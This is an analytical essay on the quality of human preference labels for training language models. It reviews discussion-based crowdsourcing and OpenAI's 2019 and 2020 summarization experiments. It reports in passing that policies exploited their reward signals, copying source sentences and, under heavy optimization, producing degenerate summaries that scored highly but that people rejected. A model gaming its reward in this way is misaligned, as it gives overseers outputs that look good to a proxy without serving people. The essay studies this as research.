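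The MicroTalk figures include only annotators who wrote relatively complex arguments during training. Without this filter, MicroTalk only matched voting at 30 cents per sentence. The filter had almost no effect on the accuracy of people's first answers, so it would have done little for voting and doesn't in itself make the comparison unfair. However, the budget left out the cost of training people and of recruiting those the filter rejected.

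A more serious problem is that the correct answer for all 20 sentences was yes, so anyone who always said yes would have scored 100%. Discussion may have helped people apply the rules, or it may partly have made them more willing to say yes, and this test cannot separate the two effects. The experiment by Chen and colleagues has much the same weakness, since it reused these 20 sentences and added only three.

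Live discussion is harder to justify than a single counterargument. An annotator in Cicero earned about 60 cents per question, 12 times the price of a plain answer. If annotators started at 59% accuracy, as in MicroTalk, the gain of 16.7 points would make each label worth about eight plain ones. If their mistakes were random, the developer would do better to buy plain labels. Discussion is worth its price only if annotators tend to make the same mistakes, as they apparently did on these sentences.

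Chen and colleagues themselves suggest that a developer who needs training data might do better to skip most quality control and collect more noisy labels. They would reserve discussion for difficult test sets and high-stakes decisions. That advice is reasonable when most items are easy, but less so when annotators make the same mistakes.

Language models could make discussion much cheaper if simulated discussions gave the same results as real ones. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a test on 336 utterances that two experts had first labeled differently and then settled by consensus. Simulated discussions that started from the experts' original labels reached the consensus label about half the time. If the consensus was always one of those two labels, choosing between them at random would have done about as well.

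### Disagreements that discussion cannot settle

MicroTalk and Cicero both rely on the assumption that every disagreement has a right answer. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) dropped that assumption in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*. They used the "lived in" sentences and a second task, deciding whether Amazon product reviews are sarcastic, on which people often differ.

The work ran in four stages, one per hour. Annotators first labeled ten items alone and highlighted the words that had persuaded them. The researchers then formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. In the second stage, each member explained their choice in a group chat. In the third, they discussed the item again and privately gave a final answer, which could be either label or "irresolvable". They saw one another's final answers only in the fourth stage. Each stage took about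 15 minutes for ten items, so the two discussion stages added roughly three minutes of each person's time per item, or nine minutes in total for the group.

On the 25 "lived in" sentences with known answers, annotators' final labels were significantly more accurate than their first ones. The researchers excluded "irresolvable" answers from the score, which may make the result look better than it was, since annotators could choose that option for the hardest sentences.

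A group's chance of reaching agreement varied with the reasons its members gave for their initial disagreement. When everyone called an item a matter of personal taste, the odds of agreement were about a ninth as high as when nobody did, other things being equal. For vague definitions and for contradictory evidence, the odds were about a quarter as high. But annotators gave these explanations after the discussion, so some groups may have called an item subjective because they had failed to agree on it.

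With the "lived in" sentences, several people said going back to the definition had settled the matter, while people in the sarcasm task complained that they had no definition. Discussion works best when one person can point to something the other will accept as decisive, such as a rule or an overlooked word. For preference labels, that might be a wrong date or code that doesn't run.

Discussion can help with perceptual tasks too. Ho and Yin found that pairs who talked did better work than people working alone on image labeling, audio transcription, reading text from images, and analyzing the nutrition in meals. Perhaps one person noticed something the other missed. For easy images, though, a quick second label from another worker costs much less than a conversation.

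### Conformity

The main objection to discussion is that people may agree because they are outnumbered or tired of arguing, rather than because they have heard a good reason. In an early version of MicroTalk, almost as many people abandoned a right answer after reading a bad argument as corrected a wrong one after reading a good argument, so Drapeau and colleagues introduced the filter. They also found that better-written arguments changed more minds. People switched answers 46% of the time after reading an argument the researchers had written and 20% of the time after reading another annotator's, but the share of switches that led to the right answer did not differ detectably.

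To test whether people simply follow the majority, Schaekermann and colleagues showed 26 annotators how others had voted and let them reconsider without discussion. Accuracy did not detectably improve, and it was significantly lower than after discussion. The benefit of discussion therefore seems to come from hearing others' reasons rather than their votes, although 26 people is a small group.

They also looked at 136 cases in which two people had disagreed with a third. The group settled on the majority's answer in about half of these cases, and in the rest the dissenter won or the group did not agree. The researchers take this as evidence that their procedure discourages conformity. That seems too generous, because they count an unresolved case the same as a win for the dissenter and don't check whether the majority was right. Many dissenters could have given in against their better judgment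 without changing the result. They had also offered each member a 50-cent bonus if the whole group chose the correct answer, which gave a lone dissenter some reason to go along.

Even when discussion improves accuracy, it makes the labels less independent. Three matching labels from one group may reflect a single persuasive argument, so a developer should not count them as three separate votes or treat their agreement rate as a sign of quality. In an extreme example, the simulated discussions in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* settled 100 of 110 disputed utterances in a test without the experts' labels, but were right on only 21.8%. A developer who uses discussion should keep the answers people gave beforehand, as both Cicero and Schaekermann and colleagues did, because those answers show how far people disagreed when they judged alone.

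## OpenAI's 2019 summarization experiment and its copying models

The crowdsourcing researchers could usually check their annotators against correct answers, so they could see when many people made the same mistake. OpenAI had no such answers in 2019, when it used preference labels to train GPT-2, an early language model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes four tasks. In the two style tasks, the model continued a passage of fiction either cheerfully or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarized Reddit posts or news articles.

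### Labels within half an hour

OpenAI bought its labels from Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Each question showed a text with four answers from the model, and an annotator picked the best one. Ziegler and colleagues used four answers rather than two because the annotator only has to read the text once. With four options, the Bradley–Terry formula for the probability that an annotator picks answer *b* becomes

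$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_0} + e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + e^{r_3}}$$

The researchers had first tried ratings from 1 to 10, but good annotators used the scale differently from each other, and their scores drifted as the model's answers changed.

Under the short written instructions, a good Reddit summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information that wasn't in the post. Ziegler and colleagues also gave Scale about 100 example comparisons that they had labeled themselves.

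For the main summarization runs, annotators worked while the policy was training. A reward model that has only seen answers from the original GPT-2 may misjudge the different answers the policy writes later, so the researchers kept sending the policy's newest answers to Scale and retrained the reward model 19 times. Training paused whenever the labels fell behind schedule, so slow annotators would have delayed the experiment.

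Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* (2019) describes how the company handled OpenAI's demands. Scale normally sent each task to several people and held back the finished batch until it knew more about who was reliable. OpenAI wanted answers in under 30 minutes, at about 5,000 labels an hour, or 60,000 in 12 hours. Scale therefore had to return each label after only one person had seen the question.

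Scale checked its annotators' work with hidden test questions instead of second opinions. A few trusted annotators answered a sample of the questions, and Scale mixed the ones on which they nearly all agreed into the ordinary work as tests. It removed annotators who did badly on them. This is a good way to catch people who click at random, but if the trusted annotators share a bad habit, anyone else with the same habit will pass.

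The tests also cost money. Ziegler and colleagues leave answers to test questions and the work of annotators who failed out of their label counts, and they say that in a short training run this extra labeling can easily exceed the labels they use.

### Five thousand labels for style

The style tasks needed few labels. Annotators preferred continuations from models trained on 5,000 labels to those from the original GPT-2 in 88% of comparisons for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 labels made little difference, as the 5,000-label models still won 48% and 47% of comparisons against the 20,000-label models. Live labeling did not help much either, since models trained only on continuations from the original GPT-2 did about as well.

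During the description task, Scale AI noticed that quality had dipped and annotators were spending less time on each question. They had found a shortcut. The most descriptive continuation was usually the longest, so an annotator could pick the longest one every time, pass the hidden tests and earn more per hour. The continuations were only 16 to 24 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, so small differences in length were apparently enough for the shortcut to work.

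Scale responded by adding test questions in which the longest option was wrong. Making labeling more careful this way takes little effort, because a few well-chosen tests can change how annotators handle thousands of other questions. But someone has to notice a shortcut before writing a test for it.

### Sixty thousand labels for summaries

Ziegler and colleagues collected up to 60,000 labels for each summarization task. They compared the models trained on 60,000 labels with alternatives on 1,024 texts per task. A majority of three annotators decided each comparison. The table shows how often the 60,000-label model won.

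| Alternative | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |
| Same method with 30,000 labels | 40% | 62% |
| Same method with 15,000 labels | 79% | 47% |
| 60,000 labels, all on the original GPT-2's answers | 64% | 65% |

Annotators overwhelmingly preferred the model's summaries to those written by people, but they liked the first three sentences of the text even better. The researchers found that the model mostly copied whole sentences. For example, its summary of a news article about a solar-powered plane stuck in China consisted of the article's sentences about the bad weather and the unplanned two-and-a-half-week stay.

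OpenAI's blog post about the experiment, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), gives the share of summary sentences that did not appear in the source. The table converts these figures to copying rates and adds the researchers' own check of whether each summary was accurate, meaning that the source supported every statement in it.

| Summaries | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
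|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 1% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| Original GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Trained to imitate human summaries | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| 60,000 labels | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Imitation, then 60,000 labels | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The model copied selectively. It repeated the first three words of 28% of Reddit posts, but did so for only 0.2% of posts that opened with a greeting or a word such as "okay". The labels may not have taught it to skip these openings, since the original GPT-2 also skipped them.

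The experiment provides little evidence about whether more labels help. On Reddit, the 60,000-label model beat the 15,000-label model easily but won only 40% of comparisons with the 30,000-label one. On news, it beat the 30,000-label model and roughly tied with the 15,000-label one. Ziegler and colleagues warn that noise probably affects these results. The noise more likely comes from training than from the choice of texts. Two runs with the same settings can produce quite different policies, whereas the choice of texts would typically shift a result based on 1,024 comparisons by only about 1.6 points, too little to be the main source. Human labels made it expensive to repeat runs, and comparing one model at each label count can't show how much the extra 30,000 labels helped.

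Ziegler and colleagues also scored the models with ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. They report significant gains from more labels on both tasks. For Reddit, the average score rose from 10.1 with 15,000 labels to 11.0 and then 11.2 as the number of labels increased. But for news, the 15,000-label model scored highest of the three, at 29.6 compared with 28.7 for the 60,000-label model.

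### Why annotators chose copies

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The original GPT-2 occasionally copied a sentence, and its summaries tended to be true when it did. Annotators rewarded those summaries, so the policy copied more. The instructions did not discourage copying, and those for news penalized quotations that did not appear word for word in the article, which gave annotators a reason to look for matching text. On this account, the annotators did what OpenAI asked, and the instructions were at fault.

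The researchers thought this explanation was incomplete because it doesn't explain why annotators preferred copied text to human-written summaries. OpenAI says the researchers themselves found the human-written summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Their other explanation is that annotators were in a hurry. An annotator has to understand the text to check a paraphrase, but can quickly see whether a sentence appears in it. OpenAI describes the resulting rule as "if the summary copies, then select it."

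This is plausible, especially given the shortcut in the description task, but the evidence is indirect. Ziegler and colleagues inferred the habit from the annotators' choices and reported no labeling times for summaries. Some of the human-written summaries were also poor. One Reddit user summarized several paragraphs about a musician as "Emma music gud yes very love magic", and an annotator could reject that without taking a shortcut.

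OpenAI's next summarization experiment makes the diagnosis less convincing for news. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found that carefully trained annotators still preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. The researchers looked at 20 cases of strong preference and judged the annotators' choices reasonable. Thirteen of the human-written summaries left out a key point, often because they were written for readers who had already seen the headline, and ten included information that wasn't in the article.

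On Reddit posts, by contrast, simple copying did poorly with the trained annotators, which fits the idea that the 2019 annotators were taking a shortcut there. But the test isn't clean, because Stiennon and colleagues also filtered the posts and kept only human-written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, which would have excluded the one about Emma.

Under either explanation, collecting more labels from the same people or taking their majority vote would not have stopped the copying, since the three-person majorities in the final comparisons also favored copied text. Those comparisons show that the policy learned what the annotators rewarded but, as Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge, not whether that was the right thing to reward.

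### How often authors and annotators agreed

The researchers compared some of their own labels with Scale's. In the main text, they report agreeing with one another about 60% of the time, and with Scale's annotators 38% of the time on cheerfulness and 46% on Reddit summaries. An appendix table gives different figures.

| Who is compared | Cheerfulness | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two authors | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |
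| Two annotators | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| An author and an annotator | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Guessing among four options | 25% | 25% |

The 38% and 46% in the main text match the appendix's figures for two annotators, so the researchers probably copied the wrong row. The appendix is more likely to be right, since it lists every pairing with its margin of error.

The correction matters for the Reddit summaries. The main text puts agreement between authors and annotators at 46%, but the appendix puts it at 38%, lower than the annotators' agreement with one another. One would expect this if annotators shared a standard that the authors didn't.

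A rough calculation supports this reading. If authors and annotators are looking for the same best answer, make mistakes independently, and spread those mistakes evenly over the wrong options, then agreement between the groups should be the geometric mean of the agreement within each group, all measured in points above chance. For cheerfulness, authors agree with each other 37 points above chance and annotators 13, so the two groups should agree about 47% of the time, which is close to the measured 44%. For Reddit summaries, the same calculation predicts about 52%, and the measured rate is 14 points lower. That gap is larger than the stated margins of error, though the authors labeled only a sample of 100 questions.

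Copying probably doesn't explain all of this gap, because the sample contained only summaries from the original GPT-2, which copied just 4% of its sentences on Reddit posts. Authors and annotators apparently judged summaries differently before the policy learned to copy.

Ziegler and colleagues knew what they wanted, but they still disagreed with one another on almost four questions in ten. A summary can be accurate but leave out the main point, and people weigh such faults differently. The researchers doubted that averaging more labels would solve all the practical problems this disagreement causes, and suggested asking annotators to describe what is wrong with a summary or propose a correction. Two people may disagree about which problem is worst but still accept that each has found a real one. Collecting these answers would take longer per summary, but it would also make it easier to tell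 careful annotators from careless ones.

### Live and batched collection

Ziegler and colleagues believed that poor data quality had limited their results and that collecting labels during training had made the problem worse. Scale evaluated annotators while they worked, so by the time it identified a bad one, some of that person's labels might already have been used to train the reward model. The researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a training run had ended.

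The hidden tests also became less useful as training went on. Scale had built them from the original GPT-2's answers, which looked less and less like the policy's new answers, so annotators could in principle tell which comparisons were tests. Since the original GPT-2 rarely copied, few of the tests would have caught an annotator who always chose the copied summary.

Live collection seemed to produce better summarizers. In the table of human evaluations, the live Reddit model has a 64% win rate over the model trained only on the original GPT-2's answers, although the paper's introduction gives 71%. The researchers also found that the latter model's summaries were often inaccurate. But this comparison only tests which answers annotators should see. It doesn't show whether slower labeling would have prevented the copying, because the researchers demanded the same fast turnaround for both models.

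As a compromise, the researchers proposed collecting labels in batches. The developer finishes a round of training with one batch of labels before gathering the next batch on the new policy's answers. The reward model is still trained on recent answers, but nobody has to label them within half an hour, which leaves time to check the labels and discard bad ones. Stiennon and colleagues switched to batches for the 2020 experiment but also trained their annotators, so any improvement in the labels can't be attributed to batching alone.

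Labeling in batches has since become common. According to *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), developers often assemble comparisons in advance and send them out for labeling together. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes the practice to the expense of consulting human annotators during training. Some recent methods also alternate between labeling and training, an approach that *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) describes as more efficient and stable.

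## OpenAI's 2020 summarization experiment and its trained annotators

In 2020, a year after its summarizer had learned to copy, OpenAI tried again with annotators it had trained itself. Stiennon and colleagues kept the basic method and collected labels only on summaries of Reddit posts. They gathered 64,832 comparisons, a similar amount to the 60,000 labels in 2019, but describe their data collection as expensive compared with earlier work. It took thousands of hours of annotators' time and a good deal of the researchers' own.

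### How OpenAI trained its annotators

The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They then hired a few annotators to do the same, discussed the disagreements with them, and wrote instructions for a larger group. OpenAI's blog post *Learning to summarize with human feedback* puts the workforce at about 80 contractors. They came from the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale AI and Lionbridge.

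The instructions list six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance: it should capture the essence of the post, be clear, be accurate, serve the same purpose as the post, be concise, and match the post's style. There was no fixed rule for trading one quality against another, and annotators were supposed to learn how to do it through practice and feedback.

One of the harder comparisons shows why a rule would have been difficult to write. A woman planning her wedding was afraid that she would cry while trying on dresses, because her mother had left when she was 14, and that her crying would offend her future mother-in-law. She also had problems with her bridal party. Summary A covered both topics but included doubts about trying on dresses at all, which she never expressed. Summary B was accurate but covered only the crying and the mother-in-law. Four annotators chose A and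 three chose B.

New annotators first went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept people who met minimum standards for both speed and agreement with the researchers' choices. After that, OpenAI paid them by the hour rather than per comparison. In 2019, some annotators had found that they could earn more by picking the longest text without much thought. Hourly pay removed the financial incentive for that shortcut, though it still saved effort.

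Before reading a post, annotators read each summary and wrote down what they took it to mean. Stiennon and colleagues call these notes "naive interpretations". They help because someone who has already read the post may fill in what a summary leaves out. For example, one Reddit user's own summary began "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which sounds as if he was dating again after a breakup. In the post, he explained that it was his first date ever, and that he and his former girlfriend had never gone on one. This step takes time on every comparison, unlike the initial training.

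Annotators then read the post and answered on a 9-point scale, where one end meant they were confident that summary A was better and the other that B was. The reward model learned only from which summary they preferred.

Most comparisons went to a single annotator, but 10–20% of each person's comparisons came from a shared pool. The researchers used the shared comparisons to measure how often annotators agreed and to show people where they had disagreed with others. The researchers also occasionally labeled comparisons themselves and checked each annotator's choices against theirs. Annotators could ask questions in a chat room, attend office hours, or discuss disagreements with a researcher on a video call. The researchers dismissed the weakest performers and kept the good ones for the whole project.

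The researchers also checked whether the annotators' standards changed over time. Most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and those of a model trained to imitate them. A change in how often annotators preferred one kind would probably have meant that their standards had shifted, but the rate stayed about the same throughout.

### How often annotators and researchers agreed

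Stiennon and colleagues report agreement rates for several sets of comparisons. They exclude cases in which someone had no preference, so random guessing would give 50% agreement. The ± figures are standard errors.

| Who is compared | Which comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator and researcher | Two summaries from the smaller imitation model | 77% ± 2 |
| Two researchers | Two summaries from the smaller imitation model | 73% ± 4 |
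| Annotator and researcher | Reward model's training data (estimate) | 73% ± 3 |
| Two annotators | Reward model's training data | 72% |
| Annotator and researcher | Final evaluation of the policies | 73% ± 3 |
| Two annotators | Final evaluation of the policies | 73% ± 2 |
| Annotator and researcher | Weakest annotators, hardest comparisons | about 65% |
| Annotator and researcher | Best annotators, easiest comparisons | about 85% |
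| Two researchers | Hardest comparisons | about 65% |
| Two researchers | Easiest comparisons | about 80% |
| Two researchers | Comparisons they had discussed | about 95% |

The hardest comparisons were between two summaries by the same trained policy, and the easiest were between an imitation model's summary and a human-written one. The same annotators would have a higher or lower agreement rate depending on the mix of comparisons, so anyone who quotes a rate needs to say which kinds of summaries were compared.

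The 77% figure in the paper's main text covers the comparisons that researchers had labeled most often. The 73% estimate better represents the labels OpenAI trained on, because it averages over all the annotators, weighted by how much work each did.

Annotators agreed with researchers 4 points more often than researchers agreed with one another, but the standard error of that difference is about 4.5 points, so it could easily be chance. In an appendix table, two annotators agreed only 68.6% of the time on summaries from the same model. Given that rate, the geometric-mean calculation used for the 2019 labels would predict only about 71% agreement between annotators and researchers. The figures probably come from somewhat different comparisons or annotators. For example, the researchers may have checked more of their best annotators' work.

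The researchers had discussed the comparisons, so their 95% agreement, the highest in the table, isn't a measure of accuracy. Agreement may have risen because one researcher pointed out a false claim that the other had missed, or because one simply gave in, and there was no outside answer to check the result against. If two researchers had judged separately and made independent mistakes, 95% agreement would imply that each was right about 97% of the time. The figure does suggest that many of their disagreements were not fixed differences in taste, since those would often have remained after discussion.

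### One label for most comparisons

OpenAI spent heavily on careful labeling, but it usually collected only one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. It did this even though the most common answer among three annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single annotator. Stiennon and colleagues tested the three-person vote on the training comparisons that enough annotators had labeled.

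The effective-number formula, in which a label's value is proportional to (1−2e)², supports their choice. If the researchers' choices count as correct, 1−2e is 0.44 for one annotator and 0.54 for the majority. The majority is therefore worth

$$\left(\frac{0.54}{0.44}\right)^2 \approx 1.5$$

single labels, but it costs three. The researchers also made mistakes, but if those were independent of the annotators' mistakes, they would shrink both numbers by the same proportion and leave the ratio unchanged.

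Adding a new post with two summaries cost almost nothing. Paying three people to vote on the same pair would have been a better use of money only if a new post and its summaries had cost about as much as three labels.

The same result provides some evidence about the kind of mistakes annotators made. If two annotators agree 72% of the time and err independently, a three-person vote should raise agreement with researchers from 72% to about 78%. The measured figure was 77%, so annotators seem to have differed from researchers mostly as individuals. If they had all shared a habit that the researchers lacked, such as always choosing the copied summary, voting would have raised agreement much less. This test can't detect mistakes that annotators and researchers shared.

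Training could reach the same 77% more cheaply. If it raised a single annotator's agreement from 72% to 77%, each later label would be worth 1.5 of the old ones without anyone else having to read the post. Training would save money as long as it raised the total cost of labeling by less than half. Stiennon and colleagues don't report how often annotators agreed with them before training or how many hours the training took, so nobody can work out whether it met this condition.

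### Throwing out the doubtful labels

A developer can also improve the average label by discarding the worst ones. Stiennon and colleagues tried this in two ways. For each annotator, they set the confidence level at which they expected a label to match the researchers' own choice 80% of the time, then dropped the labels below it. This made the reward model less accurate. In a separate test, they left out the annotators who agreed with the researchers least, which did not help.

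The effective-number formula suggests why removing the weakest annotators brought no benefit. Suppose a developer has 10,000 labels that match the researchers' choices 77% of the time. These are equivalent to 10,000 × 0.54², or 2,916, labels that always match. Adding 2,000 labels that match 65% of the time lowers the average value of 1−2e to 0.50 but raises the number of labels to 12,000, which gives 12,000 × 0.50², or 3,000, so the weaker labels help a little. If they matched only 60% of the time, the total would fall to about 2,800, and the developer would do better to drop them. The break-even point in this example is about 63%. Even OpenAI's weakest annotators were above it, matching researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons.

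The result supports keeping doubtful labels that are already paid for, as OpenAI's were, since keeping them is free. It doesn't show that such labels are worth buying, so Kaufmann and colleagues go further than the evidence when they take it as a sign that "a larger quantity is still generally better." In the example above, the 2,000 weaker labels add the equivalent of 84 perfect ones, while 2,000 more labels of the better kind would add 583. OpenAI's researchers had also dismissed their worst annotators beforehand, so they were not testing what happens when a developer skips quality control.

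A low-confidence label isn't necessarily a bad one either. Two summaries may be about equally good, and a careful annotator would then be unsure. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* provides some detail on this point. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes an independent attempt to reproduce OpenAI's results with newer models and the same public labels. Its largest reward model, with 6.9 billion parameters, predicted annotators' choices with the following accuracy:

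| Position on the 9-point scale | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 80% and 77% |
| 2 and 8 | 72% and 70% |
| 3 and 7 | 67% and 66% |
| 4 and 6 | 59% and 58% |

The paper treats 1 as the lowest confidence and describes the reward model's strong performance there as odd. Probably both ends of the scale mean high confidence, one for each summary, which would explain the result and fits the near-perfect symmetry of the table. Answers next to the middle are close calls, but they still contained some information, because the reward model predicted them better than chance.

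Accuracy also varied between batches of labels, from 63% to 77% for the same reward model. Some batches contained harder comparisons than others because OpenAI chose which models to sample from as it went along, without a systematic plan. A low score therefore does not necessarily mean that the labeling was careless.

### What more comparisons would have bought

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, while each doubling of model size raised it by about 1.8 points.

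Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons doubles the data three times and gains about 3.3 points in total. Another 1.1 points would have required 64,000 more comparisons. The existing ones took thousands of hours, and even 2,000 hours works out to nearly two minutes each, so this would have been a lot of labeling work for a small improvement. A larger model needs more computing power but no new labels.

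The measured gains understate the real ones. If labeling errors are independent, 72% agreement implies that about 17% of the held-out labels were wrong, and a true gain of 1.7 points would appear as only 1.1. These errors shrink the measured benefits of more data and larger models by the same proportion, so they don't change which benefit is larger.

By the scaling result, tripling the number of singly labeled comparisons (about 1.6 doublings) would add about 1.7 points of accuracy. Getting three votes on each existing comparison takes the same number of labels but increases the information by only about half. That would add around 0.6 points, if information from extra votes helps as much as information from new comparisons. For OpenAI's budget, new comparisons were clearly the better choice.

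The experiment doesn't measure the value of careful labeling, because the researchers varied only the number of labels. They had no labels from a quick, untrained workforce, so the experiment can't show whether such a workforce would have produced a similar curve that started lower, or one that flattened out early because everyone made the same mistakes.

One result does show random errors canceling. The final 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, trained mostly on comparisons labeled only once, agreed with researchers on 78% of comparisons between the smaller imitation model's summaries, as often as an individual annotator did. Groups of at least three annotators agreed with researchers 84% of the time, so volume had made the reward model about as reliable as one trained person but less reliable than several.

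### Length and overoptimization

Trained annotators still liked long summaries. OpenAI says the policy adapted to this preference and wrote summaries close to the maximum length. Annotators preferred the larger policy's summaries to human-written ones in about 70% of comparisons, and in about 65% after the researchers adjusted for length.

It is hard to say whether this preference was a mistake. A longer summary can cover more of the post, and the researchers regard the trade-off between coverage and brevity as partly arbitrary. They may have shared the preference. When both summaries came from the smaller imitation model, researchers chose the longer one 55.5% of the time and annotators 54.4%. Comparing the annotators' choices with the researchers' would not have revealed a preference that both groups shared.

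The reward model, however, favored length more than people did. The researchers had annotators make small edits to improve summaries, then asked other annotators to compare the edited and original versions. When the edit made the summary longer, people and the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model both preferred it about 89% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred it 76% of the time and the reward model only 66% (63% in the paper's main text). The reward model may therefore learn too simple a rule even from reasonable labels. Adding more comparisons in which the shorter summary is better would probably correct this, but labeling more of the same comparisons with greater care might not.

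Careful labels did not prevent overoptimization either. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an earlier reward model, which had learned from about 47,000 comparisons, and varied how far each policy could drift from its starting point. The summaries improved with a little training, but with much more, annotators liked them less and less even as the reward model's scores kept rising. Given a Reddit post asking whether 28 was too late to take up gymnastics, the most heavily trained policy produced a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and later included a demand for a change of policy. Any annotator would have rejected this, but the reward model had learned from a narrow range of more ordinary summaries.

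### Whether the training made the summaries better

The 2020 experiment has become a standard example in arguments for careful labeling. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, calls the quality of feedback pivotal and reports that Stiennon and colleagues attributed an earlier failure to low-quality feedback. OpenAI likewise says that its earlier annotators often gave high ratings to summaries the researchers thought were average, that this affected the models, and that it invested heavily in data quality in response.

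There is fairly good evidence that the annotators' judgments moved closer to the researchers'. The raw agreement rates can't be compared directly, because annotators chose among four summaries in 2019 and two in 2020. But each rate can be rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. The table uses the 2019 paper's appendix figures for Reddit posts and the 2020 figures for the smaller imitation model.

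| Who is compared | 2019, four summaries | 2020, two summaries | 2019, adjusted for guessing | 2020, adjusted for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 61% | 73% | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Two annotators | 46% | 69% | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Researcher and annotator | 38% | 77% | 0.17 | 0.54 |

The researchers agreed with one another about equally well in both years, which suggests that the task had not become much easier, but their agreement with the annotators tripled. The adjustment is only approximate, and the 2020 figure for researchers and annotators may be too high for the reason given earlier. With the 73% agreement estimated for the training data, the adjusted figure would be 0.46, still a large improvement.

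The training may not be the only cause of this improvement. OpenAI also tested people and kept only those who agreed with the researchers, so it may mostly have found annotators who already judged that way. Hourly pay, clearer instructions and the removal of the half-hour deadline could each have helped too. A developer would like to know which of these mattered, because changing how people are paid is much cheaper than holding one-on-one video calls with them.

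It's harder still to show that better labels led to better summaries, because Stiennon and colleagues made other changes too. They used much larger models, and they found that size alone makes a reward model more accurate. They collected labels in batches instead of live, filtered the Reddit posts, and removed very short or very long human-written summaries. They also separated the policy from the value function, which estimates during training how much reward an answer will earn. The two had shared parameters in 2019, and a direct test showed that separating them earned the policy clearly higher rewards. The researchers didn't separately test the effects of batch collection or filtering. No run used the new models and the new algorithm with labels from untrained annotators.

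The trained annotators may not be the reason the copying disappeared. Of the pairs of neighboring words in the larger policy's summaries, 46% also appeared in the same order in the post, compared with 49% for the imitation model it started from. Training on preference labels no longer made the summaries more like copies. But OpenAI had already seen little copying without trained annotators in 2019, when a policy that Ziegler and colleagues trained to imitate human-written summaries before training it on preference labels copied only 6% of its sentences on Reddit. The 2020 policies all began with imitation too, so they might have avoided wholesale copying even with the old annotators. The 2019 model with the imitation step still made many false statements, and better labels may have helped more with those.

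Given two summaries from the smaller imitation model, the 2020 annotators chose the one with more copied text 58% of the time, and the researchers chose it 62% of the time. The annotators had apparently learned a standard that included a mild preference for the post's own words, perhaps because such summaries are more often accurate.

Win rates can't be compared between the two experiments because the judges and the human-written summaries were both different. In 2019, annotators preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts, compared with about 70% for the larger policy in 2020. This gap doesn't show that the 2019 summaries were better. A fair comparison would require the same people to judge both policies, and the paper reports no such test.

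Even the 70% depends on who was judging. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, an online forum discussion with the same title as OpenAI's blog post, one commenter points out that the annotators who evaluated the policies seem to have also provided the training labels. A policy trained to please certain people will do better with them than a model that wasn't trained on their choices. This objection is reasonable, but the agreement rates partly address it. Researchers agreed with annotators on 73% of the final comparisons, as often as annotators agreed with one another, so the policies' advantage did not come only from tastes unique to the annotators. Still, the researchers had trained the annotators, and Reddit readers who had never met either group might have chosen differently.

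A cleaner experiment would have given trained and untrained annotators equal budgets, trained a policy on each set of labels, and asked new people to compare the results. That would have been expensive, since reinforcement learning for the larger policy alone took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for about 320 days. Because of the cost, the researchers also didn't test having their annotators spend the same hours writing good summaries for a model to imitate, and nobody knows how well that would have worked.

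### Researchers as the standard

All of these agreement figures rest on the assumption that the researchers' choices are a good standard. Stiennon and colleagues say they wanted summaries that were as good as possible by their own judgment, and hired annotators because they couldn't do all the comparisons themselves. Agreement with researchers is the right measure for that purpose. An annotator might reasonably have preferred vague but entertaining summaries, but those choices would not have reflected the judgment the researchers wanted applied.

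Agreement with researchers is still an imprecise standard. If two researchers agree 73% of the time and make independent mistakes, each is right about 84% of the time. A perfect annotator would then agree with a given researcher only about 84% of the time, and the researchers would count the other 16% as the annotator's errors. A developer who dismisses people over small differences in agreement will sometimes dismiss the better judge. Researchers can reduce this noise by discussing the test questions first, but they may then treat one persuasive person's opinion as the correct answer.

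The training also taught annotators how to settle questions that have no single right answer. Someone who chose summary B for the bride's post may have had a considered reason, such as thinking a false statement is worse than an omission. The instructions put essence above accuracy, which favors A, and an annotator who learned this order would agree with the researchers more often. Labels that follow one rule give the reward model a more consistent signal, but they also hide disagreement among people. This does little harm for summaries, and a developer who wants accuracy to come first can change the instructions.

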